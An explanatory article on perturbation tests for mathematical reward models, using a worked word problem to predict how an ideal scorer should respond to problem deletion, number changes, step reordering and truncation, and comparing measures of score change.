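# Perturbation tests for reward models: deleting the problem, changing numbers, reordering and cutting off reasoning steps

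## What reward models score and what a perturbation test asks

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a problem and a response to it and outputs a score, which should reflect how good the response is. Developers usually make one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small part that outputs a score, then training the result on responses whose quality they already know. In a perturbation test, a researcher edits one part of the reward model's input, scores the edited version, and uses the change in score to infer what the score depends on. Most published tests use solutions to mathematics problems because a program can easily check whether a final answer is right.

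Jeff lives 3 miles from his workplace and makes the round trip on foot 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? A language model might write a solution to this word problem in three steps: "There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles", then "Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles", then "The answer is 30". OpenAI researchers introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems of about this difficulty, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They also trained reward models, which they called verifiers, to judge whether a solution was correct. They then generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one that the verifier ranked highest.

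### Where the scores go

That last procedure now goes by the name of best-of-N. For a problem x, a language model samples N solutions, and the user keeps the one with the highest score r:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y)$$

Scores can also guide a solution while the language model is still writing it. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes beam search, in which the language model proposes several versions of the next step, the reward model scores each partial solution, and only the highest-scoring ones go on to another step.

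In reinforcement learning, the language model writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. This needs a more reliable score than best-of-N does, because training shifts the language model towards whatever raises the score, including text that no one had sampled before. Best-of-N only needs a correct candidate to score highest among the N candidates.

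Developers also use reward models to filter data, keeping high-scoring solutions as training text and dropping the rest. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead used their current reward model to choose solutions for human labelling, picking those that scored high but ended in a wrong answer. They knew the reward model had made a mistake somewhere in each of these, so human labels on them were more useful.

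### Outcome scores and step scores

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a solution was correct and used its prediction at the last token (a word or word fragment) as the score. They took most of the labels from an automatic check of the final answer. They point out that this check misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, counting them as correct.

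A process reward model, or PRM, gives a score after each step. For Jeff's solution it returns three numbers. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and gathered about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. When they then ran best-of-N with 1,860 samples per problem on 500 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K, the PRM picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, with no reward model at all, gave 69.6%. (The two reward models had different training sets, so the gap does not measure the value of step labels alone.)

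The meaning of a step score is not fully settled. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use the term PRM for two kinds of model.

On one reading, the score is the probability that the solution will end correctly, given the problem and the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes it as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

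where s₁ to sₜ are the first t steps. Labels for this quantity need no human. A language model finishes the solution several times from step t, and the share of endings that match the known answer estimates qₜ. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation.

On the other reading, the score is the probability that the step itself is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the steps before it. Later steps inherit the error, which makes it unclear whether they count as correct on their own, so most datasets of this kind have labels only up to the first error.

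A step's correctness and the probability of reaching the right answer from it can differ in either direction. "There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles" is a correct step, and a scorer of steps should put it close to 1. But if the language model that finishes the solution often gets the second multiplication wrong, the probability of ending correctly might be 0.7. If the first step were instead "3 × 2 = 5 miles", it would be wrong, but a strong model may correct the error and still arrive at 30. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a common labelling rule that would mark this wrong step as correct if any one of eight completions from it reached the right answer. They argue that a model trained on such labels is really a value model, which predicts future success, and that this mismatch makes it weak at locating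 errors.

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs a single number per solution, so a PRM needs an aggregation rule. Zeng and colleagues define three. With n steps and step scores p₁ to pₙ:

- last score: pₙ
- minimum: the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ
- mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

If Jeff's three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the solution gets 0.9 by the last score, 0.6 by the minimum and 0.8 by the mean. Lightman and colleagues used a fourth rule, the product, which here is about 0.49. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier ones were, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The product also falls as solutions get longer, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. The mean can stay high despite a fatal step, since nine steps at 0.95 and one fatal step at 0.05 average 0.86.

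Which rule makes sense depends on what the step scores mean. If each score estimates the probability that the solution will end correctly, it already accounts for every step so far. The last score is then the natural summary, and multiplying the scores would count the same evidence several times. If each score instead measures whether that step is correct, the last score is a poor choice, because a solution can go wrong at step 1 and make no further mistakes, and the training labels did not specify what to output after an error. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in best-of-N selection, where the last score did better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product and minimum did better for those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) follow the same logic with two openly available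 PRMs that many perturbation tests use. They take the last score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to detect the first error. They note that the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

The rule for combining step scores also affects how much of an edit's effect a perturbation test can detect. A PRM usually computes the score at step t from only the problem and steps 1 to t. An edit to Jeff's second step therefore can't change the score of his first, while an edit to the problem can change all three. Suppose an edit lowers one step score by 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean drops by 0.2 in a three-step solution and by 0.05 in a twelve-step one. The minimum drops only if that step's score falls below the previous lowest, and the last score changes only if that step was the last.

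### Two ways to train

Step scores and outcome scores both usually come from training on correctness labels. For a solution y to problem x, let z be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r(x, y) lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the labelled examples:

$$L = -\left[\, z \log r(x,y) + (1 - z)\log\big(1 - r(x,y)\big) \right]$$

A confident but wrong score produces a large loss, and the average loss is lowest when r(x, y) equals the probability that y is correct given x. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) define the ideal reward as that probability. PRMs that score step correctness use the same loss at the end of each step. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes this loss for sequences in which each step before the first error is labeled 1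 and the first error is labeled 0 and ends the sequence.

The older approach, still the standard one for training chatbots on human preferences, uses pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability of that choice:

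$$P(y_a \text{ beats } y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\right)}}$$

Training raises this probability for each pair as people ranked it. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to Jeff's problem would not change the training objective. The objective therefore does not fix the overall level of the scores for each problem. If a researcher edits the problem and every solution's score falls by the same amount, a model trained on pairs may only have shifted this arbitrary level, and best-of-N would pick the same solution as before. For a model trained on correctness labels, the same fall means that the model gives every solution a lower probability of being correct.

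### Why accuracy does not settle what a score depends on

Researchers mostly judge reward models by best-of-N accuracy. High accuracy is good evidence that a model is useful for best-of-N, but it tells us much less about how the model arrives at its scores. All N candidates answer the same problem, so a scorer can rank them well without using the problem at all. Suppose one candidate for Jeff's problem ends with "6 × 5 = 35", which is wrong whatever the problem is. Another leaves out the walk home and writes "3 × 5 = 15", which is correct arithmetic, so a reader needs the problem to find the mistake. If most wrong candidates contain arithmetic errors like the first, a scorer that only checks arithmetic will have very high accuracy.

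Zhang and colleagues ran into a real case of good selection without good checking. They trained PRMs on differently labelled data and measured each one twice: by best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and by its F1 score on ProcessBench, a test that asks for the first wrong step in a solution. (F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.)

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
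|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, their own data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three models rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 and on finding errors. Their best-of-8 scores differ by only one point, which may well be noise, but in that case best-of-8 is hardly able to separate models that differ by 16 points at finding errors. The reversal doesn't hold for every model, since a fourth PRM, trained on an older Monte Carlo dataset called Math-Shepherd, came last on both measures.

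Solutions that reach the right answer by faulty steps are part of the explanation. Best-of-N counts them as successes, so it doesn't penalize a PRM for scoring them high. On ProcessBench cases of this kind, every openly available PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested, except the two they released, found the wrong step less than half the time on average. For four PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which Zhang and colleagues interpreted as a shift from judging the process to judging the answer. That interpretation is open to doubt for PRMs that estimate the chance of success, because a good estimate should fall as a failing solution has fewer steps left in which to recover.

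### Four edits to one input

A perturbation test addresses the question more directly by keeping the reward model fixed and changing one thing in the input. Four edits recur in the literature, and Jeff's problem is short enough to show them all in full.

| Edit | Problem as the reward model reads it | Solution as the reward model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jeff lives 3 miles from his workplace and makes the round trip on foot 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? | There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles. Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles. The answer is 30. |
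| Problem deletion | (empty) | There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles. Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles. The answer is 30. |
| Number change | Jeff lives **4** miles from his workplace and makes the round trip on foot 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? | There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles. Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles. The answer is 30. |
| Step reordering | Jeff lives 3 miles from his workplace and makes the round trip on foot 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? | Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles. There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles. The answer is 30. |
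| Truncation | Jeff lives 3 miles from his workplace and makes the round trip on foot 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? | There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles. |

A researcher can vary these edits by changing a number in the solution instead of the problem, cutting the opening steps instead of the closing ones, or leaving only "The answer is 30". Problem replacement is similar to problem deletion, but it puts Jeff's solution under a different problem. Xu and colleagues tested several of these edits in 2025 and concluded that reward models respond more to consistency than to whether a solution answers its problem.

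The same fall in score can be right after one edit and a fault after another, because only some edits make the solution wrong. If Jeff's walk is changed to 4 miles, he covers 40 miles a week and the old solution is wrong. Deleting the problem doesn't make any line of the arithmetic false.

Researchers studying chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, run similar tests on the model that writes the solution rather than on the reward model that scores it. They alter or remove the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, for instance, measures the cumulative effect of the reasoning on the final answer.

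## Predicting how a correct scorer would respond to each edit

A change in a reward model's score is evidence of a fault only if a correct scorer would have responded differently, and the same is true when the score doesn't change. Suppose the score for Jeff's solution drops by 0.02 when a researcher deletes the problem, and by 0.9 when she changes the walk from 3 miles to 8. Until she knows how a correct scorer would respond to each edit, she can't conclude that the model hardly uses the problem or that it is too sensitive to changes in numbers.

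A correct scorer is an imagined reward model that always returns the true probability that a solution is correct, given its input. When the input includes the whole problem, this is the ideal reward that Xu and colleagues define:

$$r^*(x, y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x)$$

A solution is "correct" here if its final answer is right. A stricter definition, which requires every step to be valid, would change some of the predictions below. For a well-posed arithmetic problem, r* is either 1 or 0 because the problem and solution together determine whether the answer is right. It falls between 0 and 1 only when an edit removes some of that information.

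### The ideal score without the problem

Once the problem is gone, the scorer has only the text y, and it must give that text a single score whatever problem it came from. Let m be the share of cases in which y is correct. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest, as before, when the score equals the probability of being correct. The best available score is therefore m, which is an average of r* over the problems x′ that the solution could be answering:

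$$r^*(\varnothing, y) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid y)\, r^*(x', y), \qquad P(x' \mid y) = \frac{P(x')\,P(y \mid x')}{\sum_{x''} P(x'')\,P(y \mid x'')}$$

The weights come from Bayes' rule. P(x′) is how common the problem x′ is, and P(y | x′) is how often the solution writer produces y when given x′. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, consider the same kind of average while trying to separate the part of a score that depends on the prompt from the part that does not. They observe that the average stays close to the original score when few different prompts fit the response.

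For example, take the solution "3 × 5 = 15 miles. The answer is 15." In Jeff's problem, he walks to work and back, so this solution is wrong because it leaves out the walk home. It is correct for a second problem in which he walks to work and takes the bus home. Suppose the two problems are equally common, and a language model writes this solution in 40% of its attempts at the bus problem and 5% of its attempts at Jeff's. The weight on the bus problem is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89, so the best score for this solution with the problem deleted is 0.89.

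Deleting the problem lowers the score from 1 to 0.89 for the bus problem and raises it from 0 to 0.89 for Jeff's problem. No scorer could score the two differently after deletion, because the inputs are then the same string. The rise is larger when misreadings are rarer. If the language model overlooked the walk home in only 0.5% of attempts, the score without the problem would be 0.99.

Jeff's correct solution is an easier case. It restates the distance, the return trip and the number of trips, so the deleted problem's answer was almost certainly 30, and a correct scorer should give nearly the same score as before. Some doubt remains because the solution leaves out the period, and it would be wrong if the problem had asked about two weeks. A solution containing "6 × 5 = 35" is wrong under any of these problems and should score near 0 before and after the deletion. The bare line "The answer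 is 30" gives no information about its problem, so the best score is roughly the share of such answers that are right, perhaps 0.6. Deleting the problem should therefore lower the scores of correct bare answers to about 0.6 and raise the scores of wrong ones to the same value.

For any one text, the change in a correct scorer's score averages zero over the problems the text could be answering, because the falls on correct solutions cancel the rises on wrong ones. The average absolute change is 2m(1 − m), which is about 0.20 when m is 0.89 and 0.02 when m is 0.99.

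A correct scorer and one that ignores the problem will therefore both show a small average change after deletion whenever the solution alone nearly determines whether it is correct. They differ on solutions that misread the problem. The scorer that ignores the problem gives "3 × 5 = 15" a high score with or without Jeff's problem, while a correct scorer gives it 0 with the problem and 0.89 without. Xu and colleagues infer from small changes after deletion that reward models depend little on understanding the problem. But their histograms pool the absolute changes for 32 sampled solutions per problem, so readers can't distinguish rises from falls or identify the solutions that misread the problem.

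### Do solutions reveal their problems?

The argument needs solutions from which a reader could work out the problem. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, asked language models to do this. The model reconstructed a problem from a solution, then compared the reconstruction with the original, condition by condition, to find what the solution had overlooked, invented or misunderstood. One of their problems has a bridge that carries 5,000 pounds, a truck and driver that weigh 3,755, and boxes of 15 pounds each. ChatGPT assumed 16 pounds per box and answered 77, where the right answer is 83. For 16-pound boxes 77 would be right, so deleting the problem should raise this solution's score. (How far is debatable, since the solution introduces the weight with "Let's assume", which might make a careful reader suspicious.)

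When Xue and colleagues gave the mismatches back to ChatGPT as feedback, its accuracy rose by 4.1 and 5.0 points on the two of seven datasets that improved most. The reconstructions must have contained some information about the misreadings, but gains of this size do not show that the problem can be reconstructed from every solution.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report related evidence in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They trained a decoder to predict a prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, from a response alone. They compared responses that people had preferred with rewrites that kept the content but changed the style. Across helpfulness, mathematics and safety prompts, the decoder's prediction was closer to the true prompt's embedding for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But the decoder did no better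 than chance at separating preferred from rejected responses, so a prompt can be easy to infer from a response that doesn't answer it well. An embedding may also lose exact numbers, which makes this weaker evidence for arithmetic than the reconstructed problems are.

The practical test also differs from the derivation, because emptying the problem field doesn't make a reward model compute an average over problems. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which covers methods that explain a model by removing inputs, distinguishes replacing an input with a default value from averaging over its possible values given the remaining inputs. It approximates that average by training extra models on inputs with parts held out. Reward models rarely get such training, so their scores may drop sharply on an empty field only because the input is unfamiliar.

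### Scores without a common scale

All of this assumes that scores are probabilities. Mao and colleagues show that averaging scores is meaningless for models trained on pairs of responses, because that training gives the scores no common scale across prompts. Suppose response A scores 1,000,000 on a few prompts with a combined probability of 0.001 and 0 on all others. Response B scores 0 on those few prompts and 1 on the rest. A averages 1,000 and B averages 0.999, but B is the better response 99.9% of the time. Mao and colleagues therefore average the probability that one response beats the other, which has a common scale.

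For such models, it is safer to predict the difference in score between solutions to the same problem. When Jeff's problem is included, the solution ending in 30 should score well above the one ending in 15. When the problem is deleted, both solutions look sound, so their scores should be nearly equal. The gap between the solution ending in 30 and the one containing "6 × 5 = 35" should remain.

The overall level of these scores does carry some information, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This cannot change which response to a prompt ranks first. But when six reward models, three of them trained on pairs, selected responses from a pool covering many prompts, the subtraction lowered the rated helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. A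 shift in level after an edit may therefore matter for filtering data even when it doesn't affect best-of-N.

### Edits that make a correct solution wrong

Replacing the problem should have the opposite effect from deleting it. Deletion leaves the scorer to average over problems that fit the solution, while replacement supplies one that almost certainly doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues put Jeff's solution under a question about the length of a red rope in centimetres. Thirty miles doesn't answer that question, so r* falls from 1 to 0. But answers to grade-school problems are often small whole numbers, and the new problem's answer may also happen to be 30. An automatic check would then count the mismatched solution as correct, so researchers should drop such pairs.

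Changing numbers in the problem has the same effect, provided that the right answer changes. Tiwari and colleagues change Jeff's 3 miles to 8 and his 5 trips to 7, and leave the solution alone:

| Problem | Right answer | Verdict on the unchanged solution, which ends in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles, 5 trips | 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 | Correct |
| 8 miles, 7 trips | 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 | Wrong |
| 5 miles, 3 trips | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 | Right answer, wrong steps |

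In the second row, the score should fall to near zero. The third row shows why a researcher has to recompute the answer after every change. The numbers in the problem no longer match the solution, yet 30 is still the right answer. A final-answer scorer should still give 1, and a step scorer should reject "There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles". Random replacement values can also produce a problem with no sensible answer, such as one about 2.5 people, in which case r* has no clear value.

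Researchers can also change a number in the solution. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert an error at one step of a verified chain of reasoning, recompute every later step from it, and check that the faulty step does not follow from the steps before it. In the Jeff problem, this gives "3 × 2 = 7", then "7 × 5 = 35", then "The answer is 35". The first step and the final answer are now both wrong, so the score should fall. Without the recomputation, the solution would still end in 30, and the prediction would again depend on whether the score concerns the answer or the steps.

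For all these edits, only correct solutions can drop much in score. A wrong solution that already scores 0.05 cannot lose more than 0.05. If 60% of the solutions in a set are correct, a correct scorer's average drop is about 0.6, so a scorer may be behaving perfectly even when its average drop is well below 1.

### Moving steps

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmless swap. One step computes a = 2 · 3 = 6, the next computes b = 5 − 1 = 4, and the last adds them to get 10. The first two steps don't depend on each other, so swapping them should not change the score for the whole solution.

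The steps in Jeff's solution can't be freely reordered. If "Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles" comes first, the 6 appears before any step has derived it. The final answer is unchanged, so a scorer of final answers should give the same score. Chi and Wang's standard for a faulty process is stricter, since they look for the first step that lacks support from what precedes it. The moved step might qualify, but the fault is mild because the problem also precedes it, and a reader can get 6 from the problem with one unstated multiplication. In a long proof, a step that relies on a result from ten lines further down would be a clearer failure.

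If step scores measure the chance of ending correctly, a correct scorer can change some of them even after a harmless swap. Suppose the language model that completes the solution gets step a wrong 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes. In the original order, a is the first step, so the three scores are 1, 1 and 1. After the swap, a is the second step, so the scores are 0.7, 1 and 1. The last score is unchanged, but the mean drops from 1 to 0.9 and the minimum from 1 to 0.7. A fair test of such a scorer on independent steps should therefore use the last score.

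### Cutting steps off

The predictions for truncation vary most because they depend on whether the score measures the correctness of the steps so far or the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Xu and colleagues define the ideal score of a partial solution as the probability that its first k steps are "correct", which could mean either. If only "There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles" remains of Jeff's solution, a score for step correctness should stay near 1, since the step is true. A score for eventual success should fall from 1 to the chance of finishing correctly from there, which might be 0.7. If the full solution was wrong, the score for eventual success should rise, because truncation removes the wrong answer. An outcome reward model has no clear target unless its training included unfinished solutions.

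Cutting the opening steps instead leaves "Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles. The answer is 30." As with the moved step, the answer is right but its support is missing.

When only the final answer is left, the definition of r* still requires a score of 1 for "The answer is 30", because the problem is still there and 30 is its correct answer. Few people would want to hold a reward model to this, since a scorer that always managed it would be able to solve every problem itself. A real reward model uses the steps as evidence, so it may reasonably give a lower score when they are removed. That drop does not by itself show a preference for long or orderly solutions.

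### Expected responses, edit by edit

The table sorts the edits by how each should affect a correct solution's score. The "answer score" is the probability that the final answer is right, the "success score" is the probability that a partial solution will end correctly, and the "step score" is the probability that the steps are sound.

| Group | Edit | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
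| Score should stay | Problem deletion, if the solution restates its problem | Stays close to 1 | Rises if the error is a misreading; stays near 0 if it is in the arithmetic |
| | Rewording the problem | Stays | Stays |
| | Swapping independent steps | Stays, but earlier success scores may move | Stays, with the same exception |
| Score should fall | Problem replacement | Falls to near 0 | Stays near 0 |
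| | Numbers changed in the problem, with a new right answer | Falls to near 0 | Stays near 0, barring coincidence |
| | Number changed in the solution, with later steps recomputed | Falls to near 0 | Stays near 0, barring coincidence |
| No prediction without further assumptions | Step moved before its premise | Answer score stays; step score falls if the step has lost its support | Answer score stays near 0; step score stays or falls |
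| | Closing steps cut | Step score stays; success score falls to the chance of finishing correctly | Success score rises; step score rises if the cut removes every error |
| | Opening steps cut | Answer score stays; step score falls if later steps lose their support | Answer score stays near 0; step score depends on which errors remain |
| | All but the final answer cut | Stays at 1 only if the scorer can solve the problem | Stays near 0 on the same condition |

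Problem deletion belongs in the first group only when the problem can be inferred from the solution. For terse solutions where it can't, the direction of the change is still clear, but its size depends on how often such solutions are right.

### How published criteria compare

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's diagnostics fit the table well. They rescore each response under its own prompt, wrong prompts, three paraphrases and one fixed generic instruction. The generic instruction removes the same information as deletion without leaving an empty field, so it is useful to run both. Their responses are general ones that people rated for helpfulness, and some might be partly useful under a wrong prompt, so there is less reason to expect scores near zero.

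Shihab and colleagues use only edits that leave the correctness label unchanged, and they treat any change in the score as unjustified. This is right for answer scores as long as the label really is unchanged, but annotators rejected 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked, despite rules meant to keep each step after its premises. The rule is too strict for success scores that are averaged over steps. Shihab and colleagues average the step scores of all five PRMs they test, so for PRMs that estimate the chance of success, some of the change may be legitimate, like the drop in the mean from 1 to 0.9 in the example above. Their rule also wouldn't work for problem deletion. Deleting the problem doesn't affect whether a solution that misreads it is correct, but it should still raise that solution's score.

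Tiwari and colleagues set two criteria. Scores should barely change when an edit preserves meaning, and they should drop substantially when it alters meaning. They count problem deletion as altering meaning, along with replacement and changed numbers. But when a correct solution restates its problem, a correct scorer would fail the second criterion, while a model whose score collapses whenever the problem field is empty would pass.

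The demand for a large drop also applies whether or not the original solution was correct, although ProcessBench, the benchmark they extend, contains both correct and incorrect solutions. Their validation checks that the intended corruption is present, for instance that the numbers no longer match, but not that the right answer has changed. The version of Jeff's problem with 5 miles and 3 trips would pass this check even though its right answer is the same.

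Another of their edits adds an unfounded assumption to a step, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", in a solution that may otherwise be correct. A PRM meant to find the first error, such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, should give the edited solution a lower score. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success, a large drop is right only if the added assumption makes a wrong final answer much more likely.

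## Measuring the change in the score

To check whether a score stayed or fell as predicted, a researcher has to choose a measure of change, and two reasonable measures can disagree completely about the same edit. Suppose a language model writes four solutions to Jeff's problem, and a reward model scores them before and after two different edits. (The scores are invented.)

| Candidate | Original score | After a uniform drop | After a swap at the top |
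|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 5 = 30 (right) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| B: 3 × 5 = 15 (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| C: 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 5 = 35 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| D: 3 + 5 = 8 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The uniform drop lowers every score by 0.3 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-4 still picks A. The swap moves only two scores, by 0.02 each, but best-of-4 now picks a wrong solution.

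### Changes in the scores themselves

Let rᵢ be the score of solution i before the edit and rᵢ′ its score afterwards. Over n solutions, the two simplest measures are

$$\text{absolute change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i' - r_i|, \qquad \text{signed change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i' - r_i)$$

The absolute change, which Xu and colleagues use, shows how much an edit moved the score but not whether the score rose or fell. It is positive even when an edit only adds random noise, so it needs a baseline, such as the absolute change after a harmless rewording.

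The signed change shows whether a score rose or fell, but rises and falls cancel in the average. When Shihab and colleagues padded solutions with steps that only restate earlier ones, the mean score of a PRM called Math-Shepherd fell by just 0.027, yet 22.4% of the solutions gained more than 10% in score. They call this share the score-inflation rate. If scores can't exceed 1, a solution that starts above 0.91 can never count as inflated, while one that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 does. The formula also gives wrong results for negative scores, which are common in models trained on pairs. For example, an unchanged score of −2 counts as inflated because it is greater than 1.1 × (−2) = −2.2.

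Raw score changes are hard to compare across models because each model has its own scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore divide the drop in score under a wrong prompt by the standard deviation of the model's original scores.

### Changes in comparisons

Best-of-N depends only on how the solutions to one problem compare with each other. The margin between two responses is the difference in their scores:

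$$m = r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)$$

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite the style of the response that people preferred, measure the absolute change in this margin, |m − m′|, and use it to reweight training examples. A large change can leave the same response ahead, as when the margin falls from 5 to 3, so they also count preference flips, the cases where the edited margin is below zero. This count includes pairs that the model already ranked wrongly before the edit. Requiring m and m′ to have opposite signs would limit the count to flips that the edit caused.

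The number of flips depends heavily on which pairs the test contains. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares a language model's scores with reference labels. The scores and labels agreed on the better response in 98.2% of pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response, but in only 67.6% of pairs of similar responses, leaving out ties. A test of mostly easy pairs will therefore show few flips after almost any edit.

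Spearman rank correlation compares the whole order of the N solutions to one problem. If dᵢ is the difference between solution i's ranks before and after the edit, and no scores are tied,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

Swapping the top two solutions gives a rank correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping C and D also gives 0.8, but it doesn't change which solution best-of-4 selects. Rank correlation weighs every position equally, so it can fall when several correct solutions with nearly equal scores trade places.

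Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which the top-scoring solution is right. It measures what a user of best-of-N cares about, but it doesn't reflect changes below the top-scoring solution. It also can't change on problems where all N candidates are right or all are wrong. The measure needs a rule for ties, which can be common. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied on 67% of the comparisons within a prompt. If an edit creates more ties and the code always keeps the first tied candidate in the file, the measured accuracy depends partly on file order. Averaging correctness over the tied candidates avoids this.

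### Correlation with correctness

Shihab and colleagues also ask whether the scores still separate correct solutions from wrong ones. They compute the fall in the Pearson correlation between the score and the correctness label z:

$$\Delta\rho = \operatorname{corr}(r, z) - \operatorname{corr}(r', z)$$

The padding that barely moved Math-Shepherd's mean score lowered this correlation by 0.128 from an initial 0.381. The measure is of little use for a model whose scores were uninformative from the start. One of the five PRMs started with a correlation of 0.10, which rose slightly after the padding.

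The seven measures give these results for the four candidates:

| Measure | Uniform drop | Swap at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Signed change | −0.30 | 0 |
| Margin of A over B | 0.02, unchanged | 0.02 → −0.02 |
| Preference flips, out of 6 pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Best-of-4 choice | Right, unchanged | Right → wrong |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.57, unchanged | 0.57 → 0.51 |

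Only the first two measures detect the uniform drop. The absolute change is thirty times larger for the drop than for the swap, although only the swap would give the user a wrong answer.

The last row would look different over a whole benchmark. If an edit lowers all the scores for Jeff's problem by 0.3 and leaves other problems alone, the correlation pooled over problems can change, even though no comparison within a problem has changed. In Landesberg's results for 5,000 prompts with four responses each, the pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both lowered it to 0.27, which is the figure that matters for selection. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the labels), and agreement about which prompts get good responses doesn't help choose among the responses to one prompt. A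 researcher interested in best-of-N should therefore subtract each problem's mean from both the scores and the labels before computing Δρ.

### Why pairwise training leaves a free offset

Recall that pairwise training doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores for each problem. To see why, let r be any model trained this way, let c be any function of the problem alone, and define a second model by

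$$r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For any two responses to the same problem, the added term cancels:

$$r_c(x, y_a) - r_c(x, y_b) = r(x, y_a) + c(x) - r(x, y_b) - c(x) = r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so the two models agree on the probability of every human choice and have the same training loss. They also give the same margins, ranks and best-of-N choices within each problem, so comparing responses to the same problem cannot distinguish them. *GenARM* (2024) places such models in one equivalence class and extends the result to the Plackett–Luce model, which covers rankings of more than two responses.

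Now let a researcher change the problem from x to x′ and leave the solution alone. The raw change in the second model's score is

$$r_c(x', y) - r_c(x, y) = \big[r(x', y) - r(x, y)\big] + \big[c(x') - c(x)\big]$$

The last bracket can take any value. Suppose r gives Jeff's solution 2.1 with the problem and 2.0 without it, a drop of 0.1. If c is 0 for Jeff's problem and −3 for an empty one, r_c drops by 3.1 on the same edit, yet both models fit the training data equally well. The two models agree on the margin between any two solutions to Jeff's problem, before and after the edit. A researcher who edits the problem to test a model trained on pairs therefore needs to measure changes in margins or ranks.

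Edits to the solution don't have this difficulty. Both versions answer the same problem, so c(x) cancels and the raw change is a margin. Training on correctness labels does fix the level, so the raw changes in the models that Xu and colleagues tested are at least meaningful.

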